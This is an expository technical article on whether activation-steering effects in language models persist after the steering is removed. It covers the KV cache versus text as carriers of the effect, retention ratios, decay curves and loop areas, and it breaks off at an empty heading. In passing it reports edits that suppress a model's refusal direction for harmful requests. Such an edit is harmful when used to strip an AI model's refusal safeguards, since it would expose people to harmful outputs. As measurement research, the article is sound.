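# Measuring whether activation interventions in language models persist after they are removed

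## What is changed, what is removed and what can remain

An activation intervention changes the numbers a language model computes as it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers use these interventions to push a model towards a behaviour, such as refusing a request or answering in another language, and to test which internal quantities cause which outputs. Many methods keep the change in place for the whole answer. A smaller number of experiments remove it partway through and measure how much of the effect remains. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) intervened at as little as one token position and found that much of the change in behaviour often lasted for the rest of the answer. Their experiments do not establish what carried the effect forward, but there are few candidates because a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps very little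 from one token to the next.

### How a transformer writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model that Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, uses as a running example, has a list of 50,257. It converts each token of the input into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through twelve layers. A layer adds its output to the vector at each position and overwrites nothing; the running sum at a position is the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu write the work of one layer on the vector h at position i as two additions:

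h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (at the next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each position separately. Attention is the only operation that mixes positions, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. The query q at one position and the key kⱼ at position j determine the weight aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in the key. The output is the average of the values, weighted by aⱼ. A mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so information flows only forwards through the text.

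After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of the whole text at each step, the software stores them in the KV cache. One parallel pass over the prompt fills the cache. Each later step processes only the newest token and appends its keys and values at every layer. An ordinary model never alters old entries, and *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes the update as append-only.

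The keys and values are fixed projections of the residual stream, so changing the residual stream at some layer also changes the cached keys and values that later tokens attend to. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the cache redundant because they could rebuild its entries bit for bit from saved residual vectors in the full-attention layers of six small models. Their claim is about saving memory, and rebuilding the cache this way does not remove an intervention. Residual vectors saved during an intervention contain it, and so do any keys and values rebuilt from them. To get a clean cache, the experimenter has to recompute it from the tokens without the intervention.

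### Three ways to intervene

An experimenter usually intervenes with a hook, a piece of code that changes a layer's activations as the model runs. Here h is the activation before the change and h′ is the activation after it.

The most common change adds a steering vector:

h′ = h + c·v

Here v is a direction representing a concept or behaviour, and c sets the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which introduced the method as Activation Addition, computed v as the difference between the activations for two prompts with opposite meanings, such as love and hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over many pairs to reduce noise. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, and v was the mean difference in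 activations at that letter. Adding the vector worked best at or near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat.

The two methods also differ in where they add the vector, which matters more for persistence than how they compute it. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the prompt, so the intervention lasts for the whole answer. They describe Activation Addition as adding its vector only at the first token position. The vector then affects later tokens only through attention to that position, so this older method was already a kind of brief intervention.

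A second type of change deletes a direction:

h′ = h − (r·h) r

With r of length one, this removes the part of h that lies along r. The operation is itself an intervention, which is different from removal in the sense of ending an intervention. Zhu and Zhu point out that it also amounts to adding a vector, with a coefficient (here −r·h) that depends on the activation. The amount deleted therefore varies from token to token, so adding back a single fixed vector later would not undo it everywhere.

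The experimenter can also discard h altogether and put in an activation g from another run:

h′ = g

Qasim and colleagues ran SmolLM2-135M on two questions, one about the capital of Australia and one about the language of France. They then replaced the residual stream of the French run with that of the Australian run, at each of the thirty layers in turn. The model answered "Canberra" every time, with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australian run. These results had to match because all later computation in the pass starts from the replaced vectors. The results for the next token would not have to match, because it would also attend to cached keys and values that the swap didn't change. For example, after a swap at layer 15, the layers below still hold keys and values computed from the French question.

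### Twenty tokens of French

In a constructed example, a user asks in English what to see in Lisbon. The experimenter has a steering vector for French, perhaps the mean difference between activations on French and English answers, and adds it while the model produces its first 20 tokens. The experimenter then removes the vector from token 21 onwards and observes which language the model continues in.

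Measuring persistence involves comparing three runs with the same prompt and settings. In the baseline run, there is no intervention and the model answers in English. In the continuous run, the hook stays on throughout and the model answers in French to the end. In the released run, the hook is switched off at token 20. Persistence is a difference between the released and baseline runs from token 21 onwards, and recovery is the shrinking of that difference towards zero. A retention ratio measures how much of the difference remains.

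The closest experiment is evidence against persistence. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B Instruct towards Italian, French, Spanish and Chinese on questions from a set of 500, and scored the output with a language detector. When they steered every generation step, the model kept to the three Romance languages well even at low strength, but when they steered only the first step, almost none of the output was in the requested language. For example, when asked in English for two types of desert biome, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", then continued in English after the steering stopped, producing "Due to the arid climate".

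A single ambiguous word is a weak test. After 20 tokens of clearly French text, even an unsteered model would probably continue in French, because language models tend to continue a text in the language it is already in. French at token 21 therefore does not by itself show that any effect of the vector remains inside the model.

### Why only the cache and the text can carry an effect

The argument that limits the possible carriers is short, and most of it follows from the architecture.

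It starts from fixed weights: the intervention changes activations and leaves the trained parameters alone. Write Cₙ for the cache after n tokens and w for the next token in the text. Pakniyat proves that in a standard transformer two fixed functions then describe everything that happens at the next step:

Cₙ₊₁ = φ(Cₙ, w)

z = η(Cₙ, w)

The new cache depends only on the old cache and the new token, as does z, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. This holds because the mask makes each position give zero attention weight to later ones, and every operation other than attention treats each position separately. Adding a token therefore doesn't change the vectors for earlier tokens, so the stored keys and values are exactly those that a fresh pass over the whole text would compute.

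This is a single-author preprint, but that matters little because the result is close to a restatement of how the model is built. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) had already described the transformer the same way, as a recurrent network whose carried state consists of its keys and values and grows by one row per token. Qasim and colleagues also tested the practical consequence by generating 30 tokens with the cache and again with a full recomputation at every step, always taking the most probable token. Both methods produced the same 30 tokens in all six models.

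While the hook is attached, the model computes with altered versions of φ and η. Detaching it fully restores the original functions, because the hook never changed the weights. Any difference that remains must come from the functions' inputs, which are the cache and the tokens.

In re-encoding, the experimenter also discards the cache and recomputes it from the same tokens with no hook on. The new cache depends only on the text, so an untouched copy of the model given that text would have an identical cache and necessarily produce the same probabilities. The intervention's only remaining effect is on which tokens are in the text.

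Here, "return to baseline" means that the re-encoded model matches an unsteered model reading the same tokens, including the French opening. It may still differ from the baseline run, which wrote its own opening in English. If the re-encoded model continues in French, that part of the difference from the baseline run is text carry-over. The part that disappears on re-encoding is cache carry-over.

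The effects of the cache and the text can be separated cleanly for the probabilities at token 21, but less cleanly after that. A steered cache can change which token is chosen at position 21. That token then becomes part of the text, so the text also carries an influence that began in the cache. Experimenters can keep the two effects separate for longer by teacher forcing, which means feeding both runs the same fixed text instead of the tokens they would generate.

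Zhu and Zhu suggest two possible explanations for their result. Steering may alter a lasting latent or "belief-like" state, or its effect may travel through the generated tokens. The argument implies that, in a standard transformer, a latent state that lasts from one token to the next and can't be read off the text must be stored in the cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) shows that the cache can carry an effect without any steered text, since a single edit to it before generation began changed how models reasoned afterwards. The argument rules out other carriers, but how much of the effect the cache and the tokens each carry in a given experiment has to be measured.

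### Numerical error

Cached and recomputed runs are mathematically equal, but their results can differ slightly in practice because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared runs with and without a cache on mathematics problems, using three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In 16-bit arithmetic, across 600 examples per model with 32 steps each, between 1.03% and 1.15% of tokens differed. In 32-bit arithmetic, none did.

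In all 31,500 pairs of their longer runs, the two texts differed somewhere, and the average divergence between the two sets of probabilities was about a hundred times larger than in the 32-step test. These results are hard to reconcile with the rate of 1.15% per token. If errors were independent, about three quarters of 128-token answers would differ somewhere, not all of them. The larger average divergence may come from comparing runs after they had already produced different words. Qasim and colleagues used a different 16-bit format and saw no differences, but they tested only 30 tokens per model.

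A single differing token can make two answers diverge, even when steering did not cause the difference. An experimenter who re-encodes the cache and sees the text change should first check how often re-encoding changes the text when there was no intervention.

Re-encoding also has to go through the model's ordinary forward pass. Qasim and colleagues tried a shortcut on Gemma 3 4B, in which 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The shortcut ignored this window, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing. In a persistence experiment, researchers could mistake such damage for the effect of clearing the cache.

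### Where the argument does not hold as stated

Some models store more than keys and values. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from token to token, which Oren and colleagues write as an output of each step and an input to the next. Hybrid models combine such a state with attention. A steering vector can change the hidden state, and that change remains if an experimenter clears only the KV cache. To remove it, the experimenter can reset both the hidden state and the cache and recompute them from the tokens.

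External memory is another gap. In Pakniyat's model of tool use, whatever a tool returns enters the context as text. A French note that the steered model saves to a file and later reads back is therefore still text carry-over, though it can outlive the conversation. If a system stores vectors instead of words and feeds them back in directly, it has another carrier that inspecting the cache and the visible text would not reveal.

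The first step of the argument fails if the weights change. If someone fine-tunes the model on its steered French answers, detaching the hook and re-encoding the cache will leave the resulting change fully in place. The same is true of a system that updates its own weights as it runs.

### Four meanings of "removed"

Papers use "removed" for at least four different operations. In the Lisbon case they leave different things behind.

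| What the experimenter does | Keys and values computed under steering | The 20 French tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Detaches the hook after token 20 | Stay in the cache | Stay in the context |
| Subtracts the vector again at a later layer | Stay in the cache | Stay, if steering still produced them |
| Re-encodes the cache from the tokens | Gone | Stay in the context |
| Starts a new conversation | Gone, if the software reuses none of them | Gone, if no memory holds them |

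Detaching the hook is the mildest of these. It stops the steering vector from being added, but the model still attends to keys and values computed under steering. These come from the last prompt token and the first 19 French tokens, since the model processes the twentieth only after the hook is detached. If token 21 is also French, the cause may be the cached keys and values, the French text already generated, or both, and we can't determine which from the output alone.

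Subtraction at a later layer happens within a single pass. For example, the hook adds the French vector at layer 10, and a second hook subtracts the same vector at layer 20, before the model has chosen a token. Anything the layers in between computed from the vector stays in the residual stream, and their keys and values stay in the cache. This kind of removal tests whether the model has turned the vector into something else by layer 20. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies this kind of test to Qwen and Llama models, where the effect on the task vanished unless the subtraction came late in the network. If the steering does not survive the subtraction, the model may never write the French opening, and then there is no French text to persist.

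Re-encoding leaves only the French opening. To measure the cache carry-over, an experimenter can detach the hook, record the probabilities for token 21, re-encode the text, and compare the new probabilities with the first set. If the model was about to continue in French both times, the text alone was enough to keep it in French.

Starting a new conversation should remove all traces of the intervention, and for a standard model with no memory it does. However, the serving software could carry traces over, because, as Belitsky and colleagues note, cache entries can be computed once and reused across many requests. This can be done for a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. In the Lisbon case, the hook came on only at the end of the prompt, so stored entries for the standing instructions would be unaffected. If the hook had been on while the model processed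 those instructions, and the server had kept the result, the next user's conversation would start with traces of French already in the cache, even though no French was visible on the screen.

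## How persistence and recovery are defined and calculated

To calculate persistence, a researcher must choose an outcome Y, a point after removal at which to measure it, and a reference effect to divide by. Different choices can give very different percentages for the same answers.

### Two retention ratios

Let k be the number of tokens the model has written since removal, and let B(k), C(k) and R(k) be the value of Y at that point in the baseline, continuous and released runs. At k = 0 the hook has only just come off, so R(0) = C(0). The released effect is R(k) − B(k), and there are two natural things to divide it by:

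same-time ratio = [R(k) − B(k)] / [C(k) − B(k)]

since-removal ratio = [R(k) − B(k)] / [R(0) − B(0)]

Suppose the steering vector promotes a cheerful tone, and Y is the share of answers that a classifier marks as cheerful based on the last few words before point k. At removal, Y is 0.10 in the baseline run and 0.80 in the steered run, so the effect is 0.70. Fifty tokens later, Y is 0.20 in the baseline run, 0.60 in the continuous run, and 0.45 in the released run, so the released effect is 0.25. Dividing it by the continuous effect of 0.40 gives 0.63, and dividing it by the original effect of 0.70 gives 0.36.

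Both numbers are correct. The same-time ratio is the one for deciding whether the steering had to stay on. Here, stopping early left the effect 37% smaller than it would have been with continuous steering. The since-removal ratio tracks how far the effect has faded since the hook was removed. In this example, much of that fading would have happened anyway, because the effect in the continuous run also shrank to 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 of its starting size. The since-removal ratio always equals the same-time ratio multiplied by this factor (0.63 × 0.57 = 0.36), so readers can calculate either ratio if a paper reports all three runs at both times.

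The ratios also depend on the scale of Y. Converting the same figures to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives ratios of 0.66 and 0.33. The ratios can differ much more between scales when the shares are close to 0 or 1.

The same-time ratio measures persistence only if the released and continuous runs use the same steering strength. For each steering duration they tried on OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu chose the strength from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. This procedure can end up comparing strong one-token steering with weak continuous steering. That comparison fairly tests which schedule works better in practice, but a ratio calculated from it would mix the effects of duration and strength.

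*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) kept the steering strength fixed and varied the fraction of tokens it steered. With half the tokens steered, Llama 3.1 8B kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction that full steering gave. Steering towards fear and sadness required 70% of the tokens to keep over 75% of the gain. These figures don't measure what remains after steering is removed, because the steered tokens were scattered through the whole answer, but persistence can be expressed as the same kind of ratio.

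### Small denominators

Both ratios become unreliable when the reference effect is small. Suppose the baseline in the example had drifted up to 0.55, with the continuous run at 0.60 and the released run at 0.58. The same-time ratio is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, but an error of 0.02 in the released run alone would move it to 0.2 or 1.0.

The since-removal ratio has this problem when steering has had little effect by the time it ends, which can happen because a behaviour takes time to appear. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) steered models through single neurons, one of which makes Llama 3.1 8B multiply when the prompt asks it to add. The product did not appear within the first six tokens of the answer at any of the thirteen strengths tested, and first appeared at eight tokens. An experimenter who stopped steering after five tokens would measure no effect at removal and would have to divide by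 zero.

Averaging per-prompt ratios makes the problem worse, because steering has little effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calculates the effect on each prompt as the difference in the model's raw scores with and without steering, and reports the share of prompts on which it is negative. Suppose continuous steering raises Y by 0.60 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the released effects are 0.30 and 0.10. The ratios are 0.5 and 10, which average 5.25. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 0.40/0.61 = 0.66, a much more sensible summary. Readers still need to see the absolute effects next to the ratio.

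### A published ratio, for edits to the weights

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used a close relative of the since-removal ratio for a different question. They wrote steering permanently into the weights of five instruction-tuned models, then trained the models further on ordinary data. One edit suppressed the direction for refusing harmful requests, and another strengthened a direction for short answers. They defined preservation as

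P = (Y_base − Y_trained) / (Y_base − Y_edited)

where Y is either the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts or the mean answer length on 300 prompts that ask for brevity. P is 1 if the edit keeps its full effect and 0 if the behaviour returns to where it started. They used two kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which it learns from the scores of a reward model.

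| Model | Refusal rate: original, edited, after SFT | P, refusal, SFT | P, refusal, RLHF | P, brevity, SFT | P, brevity, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97, 0.08, 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96, 0.01, 0.51 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98, 0.04, 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99, 0.12, 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
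| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60, 0.04, 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under SFT and 2% under RLHF. The likely reason is that only about 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals (roughly 260 of 262,144, by the paper's estimate).

The brevity result for Qwen3 14B shows the small-denominator problem in real data. The model's answers were short before the edit, at 30.8 tokens. The edit cut them to 17.1, and SFT raised them to 26.8, which gives P = 0.29. On Llama 3.1 8B, where the edit cut answers from 169.8 tokens to 85.1, the same increase of 9.7 tokens would have lowered P by only 0.11.

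P also lacks a matched baseline, because Y_base is measured before the training, and training changes unedited models too. Glass and colleagues trained unedited copies as a control, so P can be recalculated from their figures. Training raised the unedited SOLAR model's refusal rate from 0.60 to 0.79. The edited model's rate after training was 0.62. Compared with 0.79, this means that 0.30 of the original effect remains, whereas the published P of −0.04 suggests that none does. For brevity under RLHF, the correction lowers Llama 3.1 8B's P from 1.09 to 0.64, because RLHF also shortened the unedited model's answers. The average P for refusal under SFT changes only from 0.31 to about 0.38, so the main finding still holds.

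To find out whether training had undone the edit itself, they compared the weights. For a weight matrix W and steering direction d, the length ‖dᵀW‖ expresses how strongly the matrix writes along d, and the vector recovery ratio is

ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

This scale is the reverse of P: 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means a full return to the original strength. The mean over 20 runs was 0.004. For refusal under SFT it was 0.010, although 69% of the behaviour had come back.

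Because ρ compares only lengths, it could miss changes in the pattern of weights along d. A second measure, −⟨U, E⟩/‖E‖², therefore gives the fraction of the edit E that the training update U cancelled, which was at most 0.79% in any run. Training changed the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but the change was nearly at right angles to the original pattern (a mean cosine of 0.071 in the six runs that allowed the comparison). The behaviour must have returned by some other route, which was not traced.

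Glass and colleagues test whether an edit's effect withstands further training while the edit remains active in every forward pass. Activation experiments instead test whether an effect lasts after the hook is removed, when the model runs on its original weights without the intervention. A preservation of 1.00 under RLHF therefore gives no reason to expect a steering vector's effect to last even one sentence after removal.

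### Decay curves and recovery times

A ratio at one value of k is a single point on a curve. Write E(k) for the released effect R(k) − B(k). If the effect loses a constant fraction of itself with every token, then

E(k) = E(0) · 2^(−k/h)

where h is the half-life. In the cheerful-tone example, a fall from 0.70 to 0.25 in 50 tokens gives h = 50 · ln 2 / ln(0.70/0.25), or about 34 tokens. But the effect may instead decay towards a lasting shift F:

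E(k) = F + (E(0) − F) · 2^(−k/h)

With F = 0.25 and a half-life of 5 tokens, this curve fits the same two measurements.

| Tokens since removal | Slow decay to zero (h = 34) | Fast decay to a lasting 0.25 (h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

An experimenter who measured only at token 50 would report a since-removal ratio of 0.36 in both cases, though in one the effect is still decaying toward zero and in the other it has leveled off. Telling them apart takes several measurements, some much later. Even a flat tail gives only a lower bound on the half-life, which may still be finite. For example, if the effect is 0.25 at token 200 and has fallen by no more than 0.05 by token 400, its half-life is at least about 620 tokens.

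In their formatting tasks, Zhu and Zhu steered the model at the start, let it reason through a maths problem, and scored whether the final answer came in the requested format. The effect clearly outlasted the steering, but a single score at the end of each answer can't show how fast the effect was fading, or whether it was fading at all.

Measured effects can also rise and fall as they decay. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) inserted a change of subject into text that language models were writing and tracked how surprising the later text was to a judge. The intervention was on text, not activations, but it gives a six-point decay curve. With an interruption every 900 tokens, the score was 3.18 at 32 tokens after the insertion, 2.63 at 160, 3.13 at 300, 2.73 at 450, 2.27 at 600 and 2.00 at 750, compared with 1.60 without a fresh interruption. With 1.60 subtracted from each score, the effect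 fell below half its first value between 450 and 600 tokens. Fitting the simple decay formula to only the first two readings would give a half-life of about 207 tokens, counted from the first reading, while fitting it to the first and third would give nearly 5,800.

An earlier version of the same study reported a much larger effect when the interruption came after a longer stretch of text, with scores of 5.3 to 5.9 against 3.1. Most of that difference disappeared once the judged text excluded the inserted sentence. Persistence experiments carry the same risk. If Y covers a window of text, the window has to start after the last steered token, or the measurement will include the intervention's direct effect.

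*Beyond the Opening* (2026) used a cleaner design for repeated measurements. It took passages of a model's reasoning that were 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens long, swapped only the first word (for example, "Okay" for "First"), and compared how much longer the model kept reasoning with and without the swap. Because the rest of the text was fixed, the wording could not diverge further before the measurement. A researcher could test a steering vector the same way by teacher-forcing the text up to each value of k.

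Time to recovery is the first k at which the effect falls within a chosen margin of zero and stays there for a chosen number of tokens. Without the second condition, the interruption curve would count as recovered at 160 tokens with a margin of 1.10, even though it is back at 1.53 by 300 tokens. Some answers will end before the effect has gone. Leaving them out makes recovery look faster than it is, so any average time has to be reported with the share of runs that recovered.

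Overshoot occurs when the released run crosses the baseline and moves away on the other side, which makes E(k) change sign and the since-removal ratio negative. Small negative values are often noise. For example, Glass and colleagues give a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.10 for SOLAR's −0.04. An average near zero can also hide overshoot if half the prompts overshoot while the other half still show the original effect.

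### Four things to measure

The formulas work with many choices of Y, but different choices can give different verdicts on whether a model has recovered.

The projection on the steering direction, r·h, takes the least compute to measure. Its sign can show overshoot, but it misses any part of the effect that the model has moved into other directions. It's also easy to measure at the wrong moment, because just after the hook acts it mostly reflects the vector the experimenter added. *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) avoided this by measuring a hidden coordinate immediately before each new push, when it contained only what earlier steps had left behind. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature, the change in how much the model repeated itself had a correlation of 0.842 with the shift measured this way and only 0.199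 with the immediate shift.

The distance between activations, ‖h_released − h_baseline‖, captures changes in every direction but doesn't show which way the activation moved. If the two runs produce different text, much of the distance may reflect that difference, so the comparison needs teacher forcing. Distances are also hard to compare across layers because the length of activations changes. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that, in four models of about 8 billion parameters, activations from natural text generally grow in length from layer to layer, while artificial ones with similar statistics shrink at many layers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at a single token into a region associated with refusal was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request, so an activation's final position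 can matter more than the distance it moved.

A third option is to compare next-token distributions, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)), where P(w) and Q(w) are the two runs' probabilities for token w. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version that averages the divergences of P and Q from their midpoint. Both measures reflect any change in the output distribution at that step, but they are never negative, so sampling noise can only raise their average. The proper reference is therefore the divergence between two baseline runs rather than zero.

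Behaviour rates, such as the share of answers in French, are closest to what most users care about, but measuring them requires many samples and a reliable judge. Liu counted a change of behaviour only if the text stayed coherent, to avoid mistaking gibberish for control. But one of the coherence checks, based on how many word pairs were distinct, wrongly marked fluent text as broken when it was longer than about 128 tokens. A check that gets stricter as the text gets longer could make an effect seem to decay.

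The choice of measure may explain part of a disagreement about how often to steer. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) replaced an activation at one token and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the model's internal features from a reference dataset. Very little of the shift carried over to the next step, and the paper concluded that continuous steering requires repeated intervention. Zhu and Zhu scored whole answers and found that steering at one token was often enough. The two used different steering methods, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. Both could hold for the same run. If a brief intervention makes the model write "Sorry", the internal shift may be gone a token later while the refusal continues.

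Behaviour can also look normal while the internal state is still altered. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. Right after a break, the intervention changed the probability of the next token by a median factor of 793. Later tokens, which it could affect only through the cache, barely changed in probability, even though the altered keys and values were still stored there. Stored changes like these can still affect later behaviour. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a model wrote descriptions without steering, so the text was at baseline. The experimenters steered the model towards pleasant or unpleasant states only while it built the cache for that text, and its later choices between options shifted with the strength of the steering.

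Behaviour can also persist after the internal effect has gone completely, as in Liu's release tests. A neuron in Qwen3 4B switches answers from English to Chinese. After Liu stopped driving it, the Chinese persisted at rates of 0.83 to 1.0, while the switch from adding to multiplying fell to between 0.08 and 0.33. Liu then gave the model a Chinese opening without any steering, and it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 with the ordinary opening. The model's activations in that test were exactly those of an unsteered model reading the same text, so the Chinese could continue without any remaining internal effect of steering.

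### Path dependence and loop area

Instead of switching the steering off at once, an experimenter can raise the strength c in steps, lower it again through the same values, and record Y at each one. If Y depends only on the current strength, the two halves of the sweep coincide. If they differ, the effect is path dependent, and the loop area measures by how much:

A = Σ [Y_down(c) − Y_up(c)] · Δc

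At c = 0, the gap between the two branches is simply the persistence after a gradual removal.

A toy equation from *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) shows how a system with no record of the past can behave this way:

dx/dt = λ + x − x³

Here λ represents the steering strength and x the model's state. For λ between −0.385 and 0.385, x has two stable values. If λ starts low and rises slowly, x stays on the lower branch until λ passes 0.385, then jumps to the upper one. If λ then falls slowly, x stays on the upper branch until λ passes −0.385. At λ = 0, x is therefore −1 on the way up and +1 on the way down. Temporarily raising λ past 0.385 has a permanent effect if λ then returns to 0. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) derives the same result for a model of how people adopt AI tools.

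A loop can also open because the system lags behind a fast sweep. In *Adaptive Quantum Matter* (2025), a physics simulation, the loop widened under fast sweeps and nearly closed under slow ones. In the toy equation, by contrast, the area settles at 1.5 however slow the sweep. Repeating an experiment at half the speed is therefore a useful check for lag. *When Regulation Has Memory* (2026), a simulation of artificial agents, follows two good practices. It calculates a separate area for each run, with confidence intervals across runs, and it states that a positive area means the downward branch lies above the upward one.

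In a language model, the downward half of the sweep always comes later in the text than the upward half. Any drift in the baseline will therefore open a loop, so the experimenter has to subtract the baseline at the same token position. The model also cannot settle at each strength on fixed text, because every step adds a token.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed that difficulty by changing the system. He kept the prompt fixed and fed Qwen2.5 0.5B a weighted average of its possible next tokens, always in the same position, so the text never grew. At one setting of steering strength and temperature, he proved that two different repeating cycles are both stable, so the starting point can determine where the model ends up. He notes that ordinary generation is a different system. Liu's results for a language neuron suggest that its effect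 is not path dependent. The closer the strength was to the threshold from above, the longer the model took to switch to Chinese, with the delay rising from 1 token to 96. Liu interpreted this as a sign of a gradual transition rather than a jump between two stable states.

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, calculated both a recovery time and a loop area for a chatbot with an explicit emotional state. The state consisted of three numbers that a program kept outside the 7-billion-parameter model, updated after every turn and described to the model in its prompt. Its update rule was

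u(t+1) = μ · u(t) + (1 − μ) · (â(t) − a(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t+1)

where a is the state, â is a sentiment score for the current turn, u is the state's velocity and μ sets its inertia. In a fixed dialogue of 25 turns, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14.

Subaharan defined the recovery turn as the first turn after the lowest point at which valence, the pleasant-to-unpleasant component, was above zero. With μ at 0 or 0.8, all five runs recovered at around turn 14, but none did with μ at 0.95. A control chatbot that kept no state also never recovered, but its valence had stayed near zero throughout, so there was nothing to recover from. The user turned friendly at turn 14, so the metric reflects the change in input as much as any fading of the earlier effect. An activation experiment can use the same idea if it measures recovery against the baseline run instead of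 zero, counts only runs in which the steering had an effect, and keeps the prompt unchanged after the steering is removed.

The loop area is less suited to activations. Subaharan subtracted the falling part of the valence curve from the rising part and summed over time, which gave 4.36, 6.85 and 21.19 for μ of 0, 0.8 and 0.95. With μ = 0, the update rule reduces to a(t+1) = â(t), so the state is a copy of the last turn's score. Subaharan attributes the area of 4.36 to the program keeping the state and feeding it back to the model, but a curve that falls slowly and rises quickly encloses an area over time even if it only follows its input, as a thermometer's reading does on a day that cools slowly and warms fast. For activations, the horizontal axis has to be steering strength, so that each comparison is between two moments with the same steering strength but different histories.

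## Persistence across layers within one forward pass

The shortest test of persistence adds a vector at one layer and subtracts it at a later one within a single forward pass. The effect that remains after the subtraction depends on how the layers in between respond to the vector.

### What the subtraction leaves

Suppose each layer responds to a change in its input by adding w times that change to the stream. A change v then becomes (1 + w)v after one layer and (1 + w)ⁿv after n layers. Subtracting the original v leaves

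remainder = ((1 + w)ⁿ − 1) v

With five layers and w = 0.1, the change grows to 1.61v, so subtracting v leaves 0.61v. With w = −0.1, the change shrinks to 0.59v, so subtracting v leaves −0.41v, which puts the stream on the opposite side of the baseline. This overshoot happens because the experimenter subtracted more than was left of the change, and it could look like a rebound even if the model did not react to the removal.

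When w is positive, the remainder also grows with the number of layers. It is a fraction 1 − (1 + w)⁻ⁿ of the change that would be present without the subtraction. For w = 0.1, that is 9% after one layer, 38% after five, 61% after ten and 76% after fifteen. An effect that survives a late subtraction but not an early one may therefore result from steady amplification, without any particular layer converting the vector into a lasting change.

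Real layers depart from this formula in both the direction and the size of their response. A layer may respond to v by adding a different vector u, and subtracting v then leaves all of u. The test is designed to detect this case. Layers also normalise their input, rescaling it to a standard length, so their response does not keep growing with the vector. Finlayson and colleagues noticed that for very long activations a block of layers approaches f(x) = x + c, where c is a constant. Subtracting a very long vector would then leave only the difference between c and the block's ordinary output, and doubling the vector would hardly change that difference.

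An experimenter can instead overwrite the stream with the activation from the baseline run. This removes all effects of the intervention at that position and layer, including u and any overshoot. If the steering affected only that position, the rest of the pass is then identical to the baseline run, so the output can't be used to measure persistence. Only the keys and values cached by the layers in between still differ. A compromise is to reset only the component along v to its baseline value. The table shows what each operation leaves in the stream after five layers.

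| Operation at the later layer | Left along v if w = 0.1 | Left along v if w = −0.1 | Changes in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract v | +0.61v | −0.41v | Stay |
| Reset the component along v to baseline | 0 | 0 | Stay |
| Restore the whole baseline activation | 0 | 0 | Gone |

### The add-then-subtract experiment

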